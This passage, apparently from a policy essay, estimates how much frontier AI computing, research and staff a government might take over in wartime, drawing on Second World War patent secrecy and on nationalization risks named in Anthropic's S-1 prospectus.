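If the government takes 20 percent of the capacity at half price, its share of revenue is 11 percent. If it takes 60 percent at full price, its share is 60 percent. The formula assumes that civilian prices stay the same. If scarce capacity pushed them up, the government's share of revenue would be lower for the same share of computing.

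The shares of research and staff under national-security status would probably end up near either the low or the high end of their ranges. If the government used existing models and ordered only specialized versions, the research share might stay near 10 percent and the share of staff with clearances near 5 percent. If it directed the main training runs and kept them secret, those shares could reach 70 percent and 50 percent within a year or two. This would take time because most of the researchers would need clearances. In the first months of a war, the government could take over computing much faster than it could make the work secret.

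The Second World War is a useful check on high estimates. Even then, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on only about one in 25 applications. Frontier AI is far more concentrated than invention was in the 1940s, so an order to a few companies could cover most of it. But the war economy would also depend on civilian AI. Arms manufacturers, hospitals and electricity companies use the same models, and a president who took 60 percent of the computing power would be taking some of it from them.

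Investors already have to consider a possible takeover. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists possible nationalization and the Pentagon dispute among the political risks in Anthropic's prospectus. Full nationalization would put nearly all of a company's work under government control, a larger share than the top of the wartime range. It would need a clearer legal basis than the Defense Production Act, which does not make the president the company's owner.
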